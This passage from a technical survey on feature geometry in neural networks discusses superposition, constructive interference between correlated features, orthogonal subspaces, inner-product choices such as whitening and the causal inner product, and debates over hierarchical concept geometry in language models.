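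In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) trained 3,200 of these networks on 1,024 equally important features, with 16 to 512 dimensions and a wide range of sparsity levels. The fractions added up to almost exactly d throughout. The paper also proves what the geometry must be when the total reaches d.

The proof uses the matrix F = WWᵀ, the sum of wᵢwᵢᵀ over all features. The denominator of Dᵢ equals wᵢᵀFwᵢ, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives Dᵢ ≤ wᵢᵀF⁺wᵢ, where F⁺ is the inverse of F on the space that the features span. The right-hand sides add up to the dimension of that space. If the fractions also add up to d, every inequality must be an equality, which happens only when every wᵢ is an eigenvector of F. Eigenvectors with different eigenvalues are perpendicular, so the features split into groups in orthogonal subspaces. Within each group, the directions spread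 equally over their subspace.

Ivanov and colleagues illustrate this with five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in one plane, while "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along the axis perpendicular to that plane. A method that returned only five separate directions would miss the grouping.

The theorem does not guarantee more than one group, though. If every feature has the same eigenvalue, a single group fills the whole space and no two directions need to be perpendicular. The result also requires the total to equal d exactly, but the total fell slightly short at high sparsity, where a few features spread across many eigenspaces. Ivanov and colleagues have confirmed only for toy models that networks use nearly all their capacity this way.

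### When interference helps

Words in real text are far from independent. "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, so detecting one is evidence for the other. Prieto and colleagues show that overlap between correlated features can improve their readings, an effect they call constructive interference.

Suppose no text names both December and July. Feature 1 is "names December or July", feature 2 is "names December", and feature 3 is "names July", so z₁ = z₂ + z₃ on every input. We can store all three in a plane along the same w₁, w₂ and w₃ if we shorten each vector to length 0.816, which makes its squared length 2/3. The dot product of w₁ with either w₂ or w₃ is then 1/3, and the dot product of w₂ with w₃ is −1/3.

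A text that names December has the values 1, 1 and 0. Features 1 and 2 each contribute 2/3 to their own reading and 1/3 to the other's, so both readings are exactly 1. Feature 3 receives 1/3 from feature 1 and −1/3 from feature 2, which cancel to zero. Plain dot products therefore recover all three values from two dimensions, even though feature 1 is 60 degrees from each of the others. If the values were independent, the same angles would produce errors.

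The general argument starts from an autoencoder without the ReLU. For centred feature values, its best WᵀW is the orthogonal projection P onto the top d principal components of those values. If the values vary in no more than d dimensions, projecting them changes nothing, so Pz = z and the interference on feature i is

(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)zᵢ.

The interference is proportional to the feature's own value, so it disappears when that value is zero. PCA can be viewed here as a form of superposition in which the right angles are in the space of feature values and the feature directions overlap.

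Real text meets the condition only approximately. Some variation lies outside the top d components and causes errors, including false readings for absent words. A ReLU with a negative bias can remove many of these, so constructive interference and filtering can operate in the same network.

Constructive interference also needs smaller weights. A network that stores features separately and filters out the interference needs directions of about length one, so the squared lengths of n directions add up to about n. For the projection, the squared lengths are the diagonal entries of P, which add up to its rank, d. The totals are 3 and 2 in the three-feature example, and would be about 10,000 and 800 for 10,000 words in 800 dimensions. Weight decay, a common training method that shrinks weights at every step, therefore favours the projection even in a network with a ReLU.

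### Months, Christmas and the Beatles

Prieto and colleagues tested this on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They removed very common words, such as prepositions, and kept the 10,000 most frequent of the rest. Each training example recorded only which of these words appeared in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. This gave about 1.6 million examples with known features and realistic correlations between them. They then trained the same kind of ReLU autoencoder as in the toy model on these examples.

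The first experiment used 12 artificial features, correlated in a cycle like the months of the year, and the geometry the ReLU network learned depended on its width. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle, as PCA would. With six to ten, it arranged them in opposite pairs, and with twelve it made them orthogonal.

The real months also formed a circle in a network with 1,000 dimensions. January appears more often with February and December than with August, and PCA on the word counts alone shows the circle. A linear decoder explained 98 percent of the variance in the months' values (R² = 0.98) from the compressed activations. No two months were orthogonal, but the circle is better evidence against orthogonality than the lack of exact right angles, because two random directions in 1,000 dimensions also have a small nonzero cosine, typically about 0.03.

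Seasonal words lined up with the months they accompany. When "Christmas" appeared alone, the network reconstructed it at 0.2 instead of 1. "December" and other related words raised this value. When all the months were present, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancelled, which prevented a false reading.

The effect was stronger for the Beatles. Reconstructions of "Beatles" and the band members' surnames had R² values above 0.5 on ordinary text, but near zero when each word appeared alone. In 81 percent of the test examples containing "Beatles", the surrounding words brought its reconstruction closer to the correct value. When similar words appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed the false reading. This is direct evidence that the network uses correlations between words, because a word would be easiest to reconstruct alone if interference were only noise.

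To see how common each mechanism is, the team tested a network with 800 dimensions, counting a word as recovered if its R² reached 0.5. The 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition, meaning that a linear decoder could recover them despite some overlap. Another 4,073 needed a nonlinear decoder. The 522 may include words that don't benefit from constructive interference, because the definition requires only some nonzero overlap, which even a frequent word with a dimension almost to itself could have. The count can also leave out words that benefit from their context but still need the ReLU, as "Beatles" does.

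### Effects of width and weight decay

With 200 dimensions, the word directions formed clear clusters by meaning, such as verbs, names and sports. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but weight decay restored them. Both findings fit the argument about weight size. A narrow network has to rely on patterns that many words share, while a wider one has room to store more words separately unless weight decay penalizes long directions.

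Different groups of words separated at different widths. The months became nearly orthogonal at a width where the first ten Roman numerals, which are rarer, still overlapped in an ordered pattern. Combining more lines into each example had the opposite effect to widening the network. It strengthened the co-occurrence patterns, and a linear decoder could then reproduce more of the network's output.

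Words with an R² below 0.3 also formed meaningful clusters, since the network can place a word among related ones without storing enough to tell whether that word appeared. A researcher who saw only the geometry could easily overestimate how well the network represents individual words.

The autoencoder is much simpler than a language model, and its reading vectors must equal its feature directions. Prieto and colleagues also trained a small transformer to list the words that had appeared so far in a text, and found similar clusters and a circle of months. This shows that the effect does not depend on the autoencoder's design, but recalling earlier words is a different task from predicting the next one. Circles can also arise without correlated inputs when a network computes with a quantity such as an angle.

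### Separate subspaces for separate processes

Shai and colleagues give a reason to expect right angles between groups of features. They trained transformers to predict tokens that combined the outputs of five hidden processes. To predict well, a network has to infer what it can about the state of each process from the tokens so far.

For a process with three states, this means three probabilities that add up to one. They define a point in a triangle, which takes two dimensions. The other kind of process they used also needs two, so tracking the five processes separately takes ten. Tracking every combination of states could take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions. If the processes are independent given the tokens, each joint probability is the product of the separate ones, so the ten-dimensional version loses no information.

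Eleven dimensions accounted for 95 percent of the variance in the trained network's activations. The joint version has 242 dimensions, but some carry little variance, so about 135 account for the same share. The main network had only 120 dimensions, too few to hold the full joint version, but a network with 480 dimensions gave similar results. The separation was already present in the token embeddings, the vectors that the network assigns to tokens before any other processing.

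To find each process's subspace, Shai and colleagues varied the outputs of one process while holding the other four fixed, and ran PCA on the resulting activations. The five subspaces had 14 dimensions in total when measured separately and 12 when measured together. Shai and colleagues interpret this near-match as a sign of orthogonality, but it shows only that the subspaces share few directions. Two lines 60 degrees apart have one dimension each and span two together, which is an exact match, yet they are not orthogonal.

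Their second test does measure angles. It averages the squared cosines of the principal angles between two subspaces. Principal angles extend the idea of an angle from lines to planes. This average, the overlap, is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 0.25 for two lines 60 degrees apart. When each process was represented by its two main dimensions, the overlap fell sharply during training in all ten pairs of processes. Two random planes in 120 dimensions would have an overlap of only about 0.017, so a low final overlap is not remarkable in itself. The fall is more informative because the subspaces overlapped substantially before training.

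The theory does not require right angles here. Ten numbers are enough to describe the processes, and a network could store them along any ten linearly independent directions and recover them with suitable reading vectors. The orthogonality is therefore an experimental finding about what training produces. Inside each subspace, the angles carry information, because texts that imply similar predictions about a process lie close together. Forcing their vectors apart would destroy part of the representation.

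### Noise, hidden outputs and the pull toward separation

To test whether transformers favour separate subspaces even when these lose information, Shai and colleagues replaced a fraction of the tokens with random ones. Each token then carries information about either all five processes or none, and the network can't determine which with certainty. This uncertainty links its beliefs about the processes, so ten dimensions are no longer enough for the best predictions.

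At every noise level from 0.1 to 50 percent, the networks settled into about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, then expanded into more as further training reduced the prediction error. With up to 5 percent noise, they ended up using only slightly more dimensions than without noise, and even at 20 percent the number stayed close. This suggests that training finds the separate form early and keeps it when the loss in accuracy is small. The preference was less clear in recurrent networks, an older design that reads tokens one at a time. One with 32 dimensions used about ten, but one with 64 used about 16.

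Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, extended the experiment to processes that respond to each other's outputs, like two agents in conversation. A linear probe recovered the network's beliefs about both agents almost perfectly. Replacing the beliefs about one agent with those from another sequence (an interchange intervention) moved the predictions about 98 percent of the way to what the new beliefs imply, although some other processes were harder to control. These results show that the network uses the two sets of beliefs separately, but the network could pass the tests without storing the beliefs in perpendicular subspaces.

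Hiding one agent's actions from the training data undid much of the separation. Exact calculations showed that the best predictor needed eight dimensions with full data and about 22 without one agent's actions. The trained networks needed 16 and 27 dimensions on average, respectively, to explain 95 percent of the variance. Whether two processes can occupy separate subspaces therefore depends on the training data as well as on how the processes work. Ehrlich and colleagues caution that a low number of dimensions does not rule out overlapping features within them.

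### What generalizing to new combinations requires

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) give a second argument for right angles in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*. In their setup, an encoder network with fixed weights turns each image into a vector, and linear classifiers learn to detect concepts from these vectors. They ask what the vectors must be like for classifiers trained on some combinations of concepts to work on all the others.

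The theorem covers k yes-or-no concepts, such as whether an object is red and whether it is square. Gradient descent trains one linear classifier per concept with the logistic loss. The classifiers must be able to produce every combination of answers and must classify all 2ᵏ combinations correctly. They must also give the same probabilities whichever permitted training set they learned from, a condition called stability. The theorem holds whether the permitted sets are all those with 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, just over half of the total, or all those made up of one starting combination and the k combinations that differ from it in a single concept.

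Under these conditions, each image's vector must be a sum of one vector per concept. The difference between the "yes" and "no" vectors for one concept must also be perpendicular to the corresponding difference for every other concept. This does not require the concepts to be statistically independent. Conversely, an encoder with this geometry supports stable generalization.

The 60-degree pair shows where the right angles come from. Suppose the four combinations of two concepts have the vectors 0, w₁, w₂ and w₁ + w₂. The reading vector r₁ detects concept 1 correctly in all four. But gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches the boundary with the widest margin between the training examples, and that boundary depends on which examples are included:

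| Training vectors | Direction of the classifier for concept 1 | Result on the fourth vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0, w₁ and w₂ | r₁ | w₁ + w₂: correct |
| 0, w₁ and w₁ + w₂ | w₁ | w₂: exactly on the boundary |

In the second row, the boundary lies halfway between 0 and w₁, where the dot product with w₁ is 0.5. This is exactly the dot product of w₂ with w₁, so if the angle between them were any smaller, the classifier would get w₂ wrong. If w₁ and w₂ were perpendicular, both training sets would produce a classifier along w₁, and both classifiers would get the fourth vector right.

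Generalization is therefore still possible when concepts overlap, since r₁ works on every combination, but it depends on the training set. The theorem also limits superposition, because an encoder can't have more perpendicular difference vectors than dimensions.

Perfect stability is a strong requirement, which Uselis and colleagues describe as an idealization. The theorem also takes the encoder as given, so it does not show that training would produce right angles. Uselis and colleagues looked for right angles in three families of pretrained vision models: CLIP and SigLIP, which learn from images with captions, and DINO, which learns from images alone. The test images varied systematically in properties such as shape, colour and position. The researchers estimated each property's vector by averaging the vectors of all images that shared that property.

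| Measure | Pretrained encoders | Untrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity between directions of different concepts | 0.09–0.12 | 0.32 |
| Share of variance explained by a sum of one vector per concept | 0.4–0.6 | 0.12–0.42 |

Directions for different concepts were closer to orthogonal in the trained encoders than in the untrained one, but not perfectly orthogonal. Directions within the same concept had a much higher average similarity, 0.53 to 0.55. The sum of concept vectors explained more variance in the pretrained models than in the untrained one on every dataset, but left much of it unexplained. Explained variance was measured on whitened vectors so that a few high-variance directions would not dominate the score.

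With classifiers trained on 10 percent of the combinations, the models that fitted this sum better also classified unseen combinations more accurately. This agrees with the theory, but it compares whole models, and a generally better encoder might score higher on both measures for other reasons. A stronger test would change the geometry of one encoder while keeping its other abilities the same.

### Whether the results conflict

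The four main results treat different things as the units of comparison, and mean different things by independence:

| Work | What it compares | Sense of independence | Angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage, Hume and colleagues | Single features | Values unrelated across inputs | 90 degrees or more when sparse |
| Prieto and colleagues | Single words | None, since words occur together | Often below 90 degrees for related words in narrow networks |
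| Shai and colleagues | Whole processes | States unrelated once the tokens are known | About 90 degrees between processes, any angle within one |
| Uselis and colleagues | Concepts with several values | Every value can occur with every other | 90 degrees between concepts, any angle within one |

Much of the apparent disagreement disappears once we separate the angles among related features from the angles between unrelated ones. The months could form a circle within one subspace that is perpendicular to all features unrelated to the calendar. That would fit Shai and colleagues' results if the months belong to one process, and Uselis and colleagues' theorem if they are values of one concept.

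"December" and "Christmas" are a harder case. A text can mention either without the other, so the theorem would treat them as separate concepts and require a right angle. The bag-of-words network makes them overlap, and it reconstructs "Christmas" poorly when the word appears alone. The theorem leads us to expect this kind of failure on unusual combinations. The network gains accuracy on common combinations and loses it on rare ones, which is a good tradeoff if its training loss counts only the text it sees. Opposite pairs in the toy model involve a similar tradeoff, since they fail when both features are active. The theorem excludes both arrangements because it treats every combination equally, however rare.

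Correlation alone doesn't determine the angles between features either. Shai and colleagues found orthogonal subspaces even when the states of their processes were correlated, whereas correlated words overlapped in the bag-of-words autoencoder. The most likely reason is that the transformers had more dimensions than they needed. The narrowest had 48, almost five times the required ten, and training used no weight decay. The bag-of-words networks had to fit 10,000 words into at most 1,000 dimensions in the main experiments, and even there the months became nearly orthogonal as the width increased. Training transformers on correlated processes with fewer than ten dimensions, with and without weight decay, would test this explanation.

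## How the choice of inner product decides what is orthogonal

An inner product compares two vectors using the formula ⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀMb, where M is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues. The ordinary dot product uses the identity matrix for M. Any other choice is equivalent to taking the dot product after a linear change of coordinates, which can change the angles between vectors without changing what the network computes.

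### Same function, different angles

Suppose one layer produces the activation vector x and the next layer computes Bx. If we replace x with Ax, where A is any invertible matrix, and B with BA⁻¹, the output doesn't change, because BA⁻¹Ax = Bx. Each feature direction w becomes Aw, and each reading vector r becomes A⁻ᵀr, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A's inverse. The dot product r·w stays the same, so the network reads the same feature values.

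For the 60-degree pair, let the rows of A be the reading vectors r₁ = (1, −0.577) and r₂ = (0, 1.155). Then A sends w₁ to (1, 0) and w₂ to (0, 1), which are orthogonal. Another matrix could put the same two features 10 degrees apart, or at any other angle except 0 and 180 degrees.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, sort common measurements by the changes of coordinates that leave them alone:

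| Change of coordinates | What stays the same |
|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map | Rank, span, whether one subspace contains another |
| Rotation and uniform scaling | Also cosines, angles between subspaces, and the leading principal subspace |
| Rotation only | Also lengths, distances and reconstruction error |

The last row matters for SAEs, even though they aren't defined in terms of angles. If we stretch the activations, we can adjust an SAE's encoder and decoder so that every latent keeps its value, but the squared reconstruction error changes. Training on the stretched activations may therefore favour a different dictionary. PCA also needs an inner product, to compare variances along different directions. A difference of class means can be computed without one.

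### What a transformer fixes

A real transformer does not allow every such change at every point. The normalization before each block divides the activation vector by a measure of its length. Unlike a rotation, a stretch changes this length, so the next layer's weights cannot in general undo it. LayerNorm, a common type of normalization, also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which rules out rotations that move the vector (1, 1, …, 1) off the line it spans.

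Elementwise nonlinearities allow fewer changes of basis. A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so even rotating the neurons changes the function. We can only reorder the neurons or multiply each one by a positive number, and unequal multipliers still alter angles.

Queries and keys, the vectors an attention head compares to decide where to attend, can be changed in many more ways without affecting the network's output. In plain dot-product attention, we can multiply all queries by any invertible matrix and undo the effect in the keys. Yao and colleagues prove that no inner product on either space is preserved by all these changes. Rotary position embedding, a common way to encode token order, permits fewer changes but still allows some that alter angles. Yao and colleagues give the example of KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity.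 Two networks whose outputs are identical when all keys are kept could discard different keys and then behave differently.

Training also selects among equivalent networks. Adam, a common optimizer, scales the update to each weight separately, which gives the coordinate axes a special role. Weight decay penalizes squared weights, so the penalty changes when a network is stretched but not when it is rotated. The resulting angles are specific to one network and its training recipe. Yao and colleagues argue that researchers should show such angles recur across random seeds before generalizing from them.

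### Whitening step by step

Whitening, the change of coordinates that LEACE uses to equalize variances and remove correlations, takes four steps:

1. Subtract the average activation vector.
2. Find the principal components.
3. Record each input's position along each component.
4. Divide each position by its standard deviation across inputs.

Many implementations then rotate the result back toward the original axes, which gives C^(−1/2)(x − μ), where C is the covariance matrix and μ the mean. This rotation does not change angles.

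For the 60-degree pair with uncorrelated values of variance one, the positions along the two principal components, 0.866·(z₁ + z₂) and 0.5·(z₁ − z₂), have standard deviations of 1.225 and 0.707. Whitening divides each position by its standard deviation, which gives 0.707·(z₁ + z₂) and 0.707·(z₁ − z₂). Feature 1 now has the direction (0.707, 0.707) and feature 2 has (0.707, −0.707), so they are orthogonal.

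The new angle reflects the feature values. For two features in a plane, the cosine between their whitened directions is minus the correlation between their values, whatever the original angle:

| Original angle | Correlation of values | Angle after whitening |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0 | 90° |
| 90° | 0 | 90° |
| 60° | 0.5 | 120° |
| 90° | 0.5 | 120° |

A right angle in whitened coordinates shows that the two features' values are uncorrelated in the data used for whitening, not that the network stored the features at right angles. Whitening can preserve some of the original geometry when there are more features than dimensions. For example, if three features lie in a plane on lines 60 degrees apart, and their values are uncorrelated with equal variance, the data already varies equally in every direction in that plane, so whitening rescales it without changing the angles.

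### ICA: a rotation after whitening

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a method for finding directions whose values are statistically independent. The usual approach is to whiten the data and then choose a rotation, which the covariance doesn't determine. Mixtures of independent values tend to be closer to a normal distribution than the values themselves, so ICA uses the rotation that makes the coordinates least normal.

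Suppose each feature of the 60-degree pair is on for 10 percent of inputs, independently of the other. After whitening, the data has a kurtosis of 5.6 along the principal components and 8.1 along the feature directions (a normal distribution has 3). Maximizing kurtosis therefore rotates the axes by 45 degrees, onto the feature directions. Undoing the whitening then recovers w₁ and w₂, which are 60 degrees apart.

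ICA assumes orthogonality in whitened coordinates but can return directions at any angle in the original ones. It fails when features are correlated. If two features have a correlation of 0.5, their whitened directions are 120 degrees apart, and no rotation of perpendicular axes can align with both. ICA also returns at most as many directions as there are dimensions.

In 2023, Yamagiwa and colleagues applied ICA to word embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to words. They found interpretable axes that stayed consistent across languages, training algorithms and even images. Whitening alone would not produce this agreement, because it does not determine the rotation.

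### The causal inner product

Researchers can instead choose an inner product that matches the meanings of concepts. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) did this for the last step of a language model in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. Let x be the final activation vector and t the token vector that the unembedding assigns to a possible next token. The token's score is t·x, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Multiplying every t by an invertible matrix A and every x by A⁻ᵀ leaves the scores unchanged. The training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not determine which inner product to use.

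Two concepts are causally separable if their values can occur in any combination. Male versus female is separable from English versus French, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination, but English versus French is not separable from English versus Russian. A causal inner product is one under which causally separable concepts are orthogonal.

Each concept has two vectors here. For gender, the reading vector is the difference between the token vectors of "queen" and "king", because its dot product with x is the log-odds of "queen" over "king". The feature direction is the vector we add to x to make the output female. It must be perpendicular to the reading vectors of all concepts separable from gender, or adding it would change those concepts too. A causal inner product gives coordinates in which a concept's two vectors point the same way.

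To estimate it, Park and colleagues assume that the amounts of two separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. Learning that a randomly chosen word is French, for example, says little about its gender. The draw is from the list of tokens, because in actual text French passages might happen to be mostly about men. Under this assumption, they use

⟨r₁, r₂⟩ = r₁ᵀ Cov(t)⁻¹ r₂

where Cov(t) is the covariance matrix of the token vectors. This is the ordinary dot product after whitening them. Orthogonality leaves d numbers undetermined, and the paper sets them all to one for convenience, without a principle for doing so.

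For the 60-degree pair, if each token vector is a mixture of r₁ and r₂ in uncorrelated amounts with variance one, the formula gives Cov(t)⁻¹r₁ = w₁ exactly. Whitening then makes r₁ and r₂, originally 120 degrees apart, orthogonal. This result follows from the assumption that the amounts are uncorrelated, so finding it in a model mainly tests that assumption.

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, using 4 to 63 word pairs for each. For every concept except "thing to part", the differences between paired words aligned with the concept's direction better than differences between random words did. Most concepts were nearly orthogonal, but related ones, such as verb forms or languages, overlapped.

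Near-orthogonality alone is weak evidence in LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions, where even random vectors are nearly orthogonal. The overlaps are more informative, but shared words could cause some of them. The pairs "accept/accepts" and "accept/accepted" share the word "accept", and subtracting the same random vector from two others gives differences with a cosine of about 0.5.

Comparing inner products gave mixed results. On LLaMA-2, most separable concepts were also nearly orthogonal under the ordinary dot product, which surprised Park and colleagues. Whitening still helped, because it reduced the overlap between word frequency and many unrelated concepts. On Gemma-2B, the ordinary dot product did not reflect the concepts' meanings, but the causal inner product did.

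The intervention test depends less on angles. Park and colleagues computed a male-to-female feature direction as Cov(t)⁻¹ times the feature's reading vector and added it to contexts such as "Long live the". This raised the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of "King" over "king". At the largest strength they tried, "queen" was the most likely next word and "king" was no longer among the top five. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, a later paper, builds on this inner product and restates in its 2026 text that the change of coordinates leaves the output probabilities unchanged.

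### Parents, children and polytopes

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) extended the method to concepts with no natural opposite, such as the category "animal". Adding the animal vector should make animal words more likely without favouring mammals over birds. Every animal word must therefore have the same dot product with the vector. Park and colleagues chose the origin so that all other words have a dot product of zero, then set the vector's length so that its square equals the dot product for animal words.

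With perfect vectors of this kind, several right angles follow in the whitened space:

- "Animal" is orthogonal to "mammal minus animal".
- "Animal" is orthogonal to "bird minus mammal".
- "Animal minus plant" is orthogonal to "bird minus mammal".

The difference between the child and parent vectors is orthogonal to the parent, but the child vector itself is not. If "animal" is w₁ = (1, 0) and "mammal" is 2w₂ = (1, 1.732), they are 60 degrees apart, but their difference, (0, 1.732), is perpendicular to "animal". The vectors for "mammal" and "bird" overlap because both contain the animal component. The vectors for a set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, form the corners of a polytope. If the model can vary the alternatives' probabilities freely, the polytope is a simplex, the shape with the fewest corners for its dimension, such as a triangle or tetrahedron.

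Park and colleagues tested vectors in Gemma-2B for 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. They estimated each vector from 70 percent of the category's words, looking for a direction along which those words had similar values. The held-out words had values close to the predicted 1, and random words had values close to 0. Each parent category's vector was also nearly orthogonal to the difference between its child's vector and its own, but not when the researchers centred the token vectors without whitening them. Results on the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 were similar.

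### Random concepts pass too

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, objected that whitening and high dimensionality produce these patterns regardless of what the concepts mean. As controls, they reran the original code on emotion words, five categories of roughly 100 unrelated objects each, and an untrained unembedding matrix. Joy and sadness looked orthogonal, though they are opposites. The categories of unrelated objects showed the same right angles and simplices, and so did animal categories in the untrained matrix.

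Their argument starts with a vocabulary no larger than the number of dimensions. Whitening can then make all the token vectors orthogonal. Suppose a, b and c are three such vectors of length one, all three tokens belong to an invented parent category, and only the first belongs to its child. The parent vector is (a + b + c)/3 and the child vector is a. The dot product of the parent with either vector is 1/3, so the parent is orthogonal to the difference. (Golechha and colleagues write the parent as the sum a + b + c, for which this fails, but the definition of length in the 2024 paper gives the average.)

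Gemma represents about 256,000 tokens in 2,048 dimensions, so whitening cannot make them all orthogonal. Golechha and colleagues argue that the relations should still hold approximately, with errors of order 1/√2,048, or about 0.02. Simplices are even easier to produce, because a few points in a high-dimensional space almost never fall inside the shape formed by the others.

Park replied that the joy and sadness plot was made without estimating a vector for joy. With both vectors estimated, their cosine was 0.22, ten times the random baseline, and the cosine of sadness with "sadness minus joy" was 0.68. This refutes the claim that joy and sadness were orthogonal, but it also means that the vectors for two opposite emotions had a positive cosine. According to a comment under *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the objection, the original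 team answered that joy and sadness are causally separable, since some contexts make both words likely. The critics still worried about what this means for steering from one emotion to the other.

Park also agreed that the first experiments lacked baselines and pointed to new baselines. Replacing the true parent with a random category moved the cosine far from zero. High dimensionality alone doesn't explain the result, because two unrelated vectors of equal length would give −0.71 in this test. But a random category also lacks the child's words, so this control does not rule out the shared-word explanation in the example with a, b and c.

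Shuffling the token vectors among the words tests that explanation. The right angles remained after the shuffle as long as the parent's words included all of the child's. They disappeared when Park and colleagues estimated each category from a separate random sample of 70 percent of its words, while the unshuffled vectors stayed close to orthogonal. For averages of random vectors, the expected cosine in this test is about −0.24 if the parent has twice as many words as the child, so the shuffled vectors were expected to lose their right angles. The unshuffled result shows that words in a real category share a component, which makes the estimates less sensitive to which words are sampled. The shuffled categories also failed the held-out test, where the held-out words had values near 0 instead of 1.

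This is good evidence that the categories are real clusters, but weaker evidence that hierarchy has a special geometry. If each of a parent's words belongs to exactly one child, the parent's average vector is a weighted average of the children's. With the same weights, the child-minus-parent differences average to zero, and so do their dot products with the parent. An average cosine near zero is therefore unsurprising, and the spread across individual children matters more.

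Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, explain the pattern more simply. Words that are closer together in WordNet appear near each other in text more often, and this effect falls off roughly exponentially with WordNet distance. They built vectors from this decay curve alone and ran the same 70 percent test. Much as in Gemma, the differences were nearly but not exactly orthogonal to the parents. The geometry can therefore be real and learned from text even if the model doesn't need right angles to handle hierarchy.

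### What an informative test would need

A useful test would compare real categories with invented ones that match them in size and word overlap, applying the same whitening to both. It would estimate parent and child vectors from separate words, report the spread of cosines against the random baseline, and repeat the analysis on an untrained network. For simplices, it should measure how closely held-out words cluster at the corners, because almost any set of categories has corners.

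Researchers can also test the claim about behaviour without choosing an inner product. Adding a vector w to x changes the log-odds between two tokens by w·(t₁ − t₂), which is the same in any coordinate system. In Gemma, adding the plant-to-animal vector raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average, but changed the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words by only −0.06. The change varied across individual mammal–reptile pairs, with a standard deviation of 1.2. Park and colleagues estimated these vectors from all the words in each category, so they held out no words for testing, and they did not use invented categories for comparison.

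The method also covers only the final layer and concepts that single tokens can express. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that the method cannot represent a relation such as Babe Ruth being a baseball player. The paper instead studies such hierarchies in intermediate layers, for which whitening the unembedding gives no inner product.

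## Angles measured in trained language models

Researchers can't read a language model's feature directions directly from its weights, so they measure the angles between proxies, such as SAE decoder directions, the rows of the embedding and unembedding matrices (one vector per token), and differences between average activations. Proxies for related meanings often overlap more than random directions do. It is harder to tell how much of this overlap comes from the network, because the methods used to construct the proxies can add to it. All cosines below use the ordinary dot product.

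### What to compare a cosine with

A measured angle needs to be compared with a null, the value we would expect if the structure in question were absent. The simplest null uses random directions. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The baseline for nearest neighbours is higher, about 0.08 among 16,384 random directions in that space, because each nearest neighbour is the closest of many candidates.

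A stricter null model uses random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the measured ones. If one direction accounts for half the variance in a set of vectors, two random vectors drawn from a normal distribution with that covariance have a typical cosine of about 0.34, regardless of the number of dimensions. A shared mean also raises cosines. If a shared component makes up a fifth of every vector's squared length, the average cosine is about 0.2, even when the remaining parts of the vectors are unrelated.

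Neither null shows whether training produced the structure. Researchers can test this by repeating the measurement on a network with random weights, using the same text and analysis.

### Token vectors

Measuring angles between embedding or unembedding rows requires no SAE and no choice of example texts. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) compared the cosines between all pairs of input embeddings in various models. In almost all of them, most of the cosines were positive, sometimes by a wide margin, and none were strongly negative. The survey attributes this to models finding similarities between any two tokens. A mean vector shared by all the rows would produce the same pattern, and subtracting the average row before measuring would separate the two explanations. Training barely constrains this mean in the unembedding, because adding the same vector to every row changes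 all the token scores by the same amount and leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, measured how overlaps between unembedding rows change with a model's width, the number of dimensions in its residual stream. They used four model families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. After they scaled each row to length one, the average squared cosine between rows fell roughly in proportion to one over the width. They did not fit a line to the points, which were noisy.

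Random rows would do the same, since their average squared cosine is exactly one over the width. That value is close to the lowest possible. By the Welch bound, 50,000 unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions have an average squared cosine of at least 0.000224, and random ones average 0.000244. The result therefore shows that token vectors are not crowded overall, but not that training arranged them to avoid interference.

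An average over all pairs can also hide meaningful structure. If each of the 50,000 tokens had ten related tokens at a cosine of 0.3, the average squared cosine would rise by only 0.000018, or about 7 percent. How much the overlaps vary is more informative. In most of Liu and colleagues' toy models with strong superposition, the overlaps between the best-represented features varied less than those between random vectors, so training had spread these features more evenly than chance would. The same comparison on real unembedding rows would test whether training does the same in language models.

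Liu and colleagues use the overlaps to explain why larger models have lower prediction loss. If interference causes the part of the loss that depends on width, that part should also fall as one over the width. Their fit gave an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. Shi and colleagues accept this as support for one interpretation of the output layer, but point out that it does not identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. They suggest testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when width or feature statistics change.

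### Neighbourhoods of related latents

Bricken and colleagues noticed that the latents of their one-layer transformer formed clusters. One cluster responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as text. An SAE with 512 latents had one base64 latent, one with 4,096 had three, and one with 16,384 had many more. The researchers plotted the directions from all three SAEs with UMAP, which lays out high-dimensional points on a plane while trying to keep near neighbours together, and similar latents appeared close to each other. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues saw similar neighbourhoods in SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model.

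Bricken and colleagues suggested that related features overlap because they have similar effects on the output. For example, a model might have several features for full stops in different contexts. All of them should make a space and a capital letter more likely next, so they would produce similar patterns of neuron activity. In this account the small angles come from the network, and the number of latents determines how finely the SAE divides each cluster.

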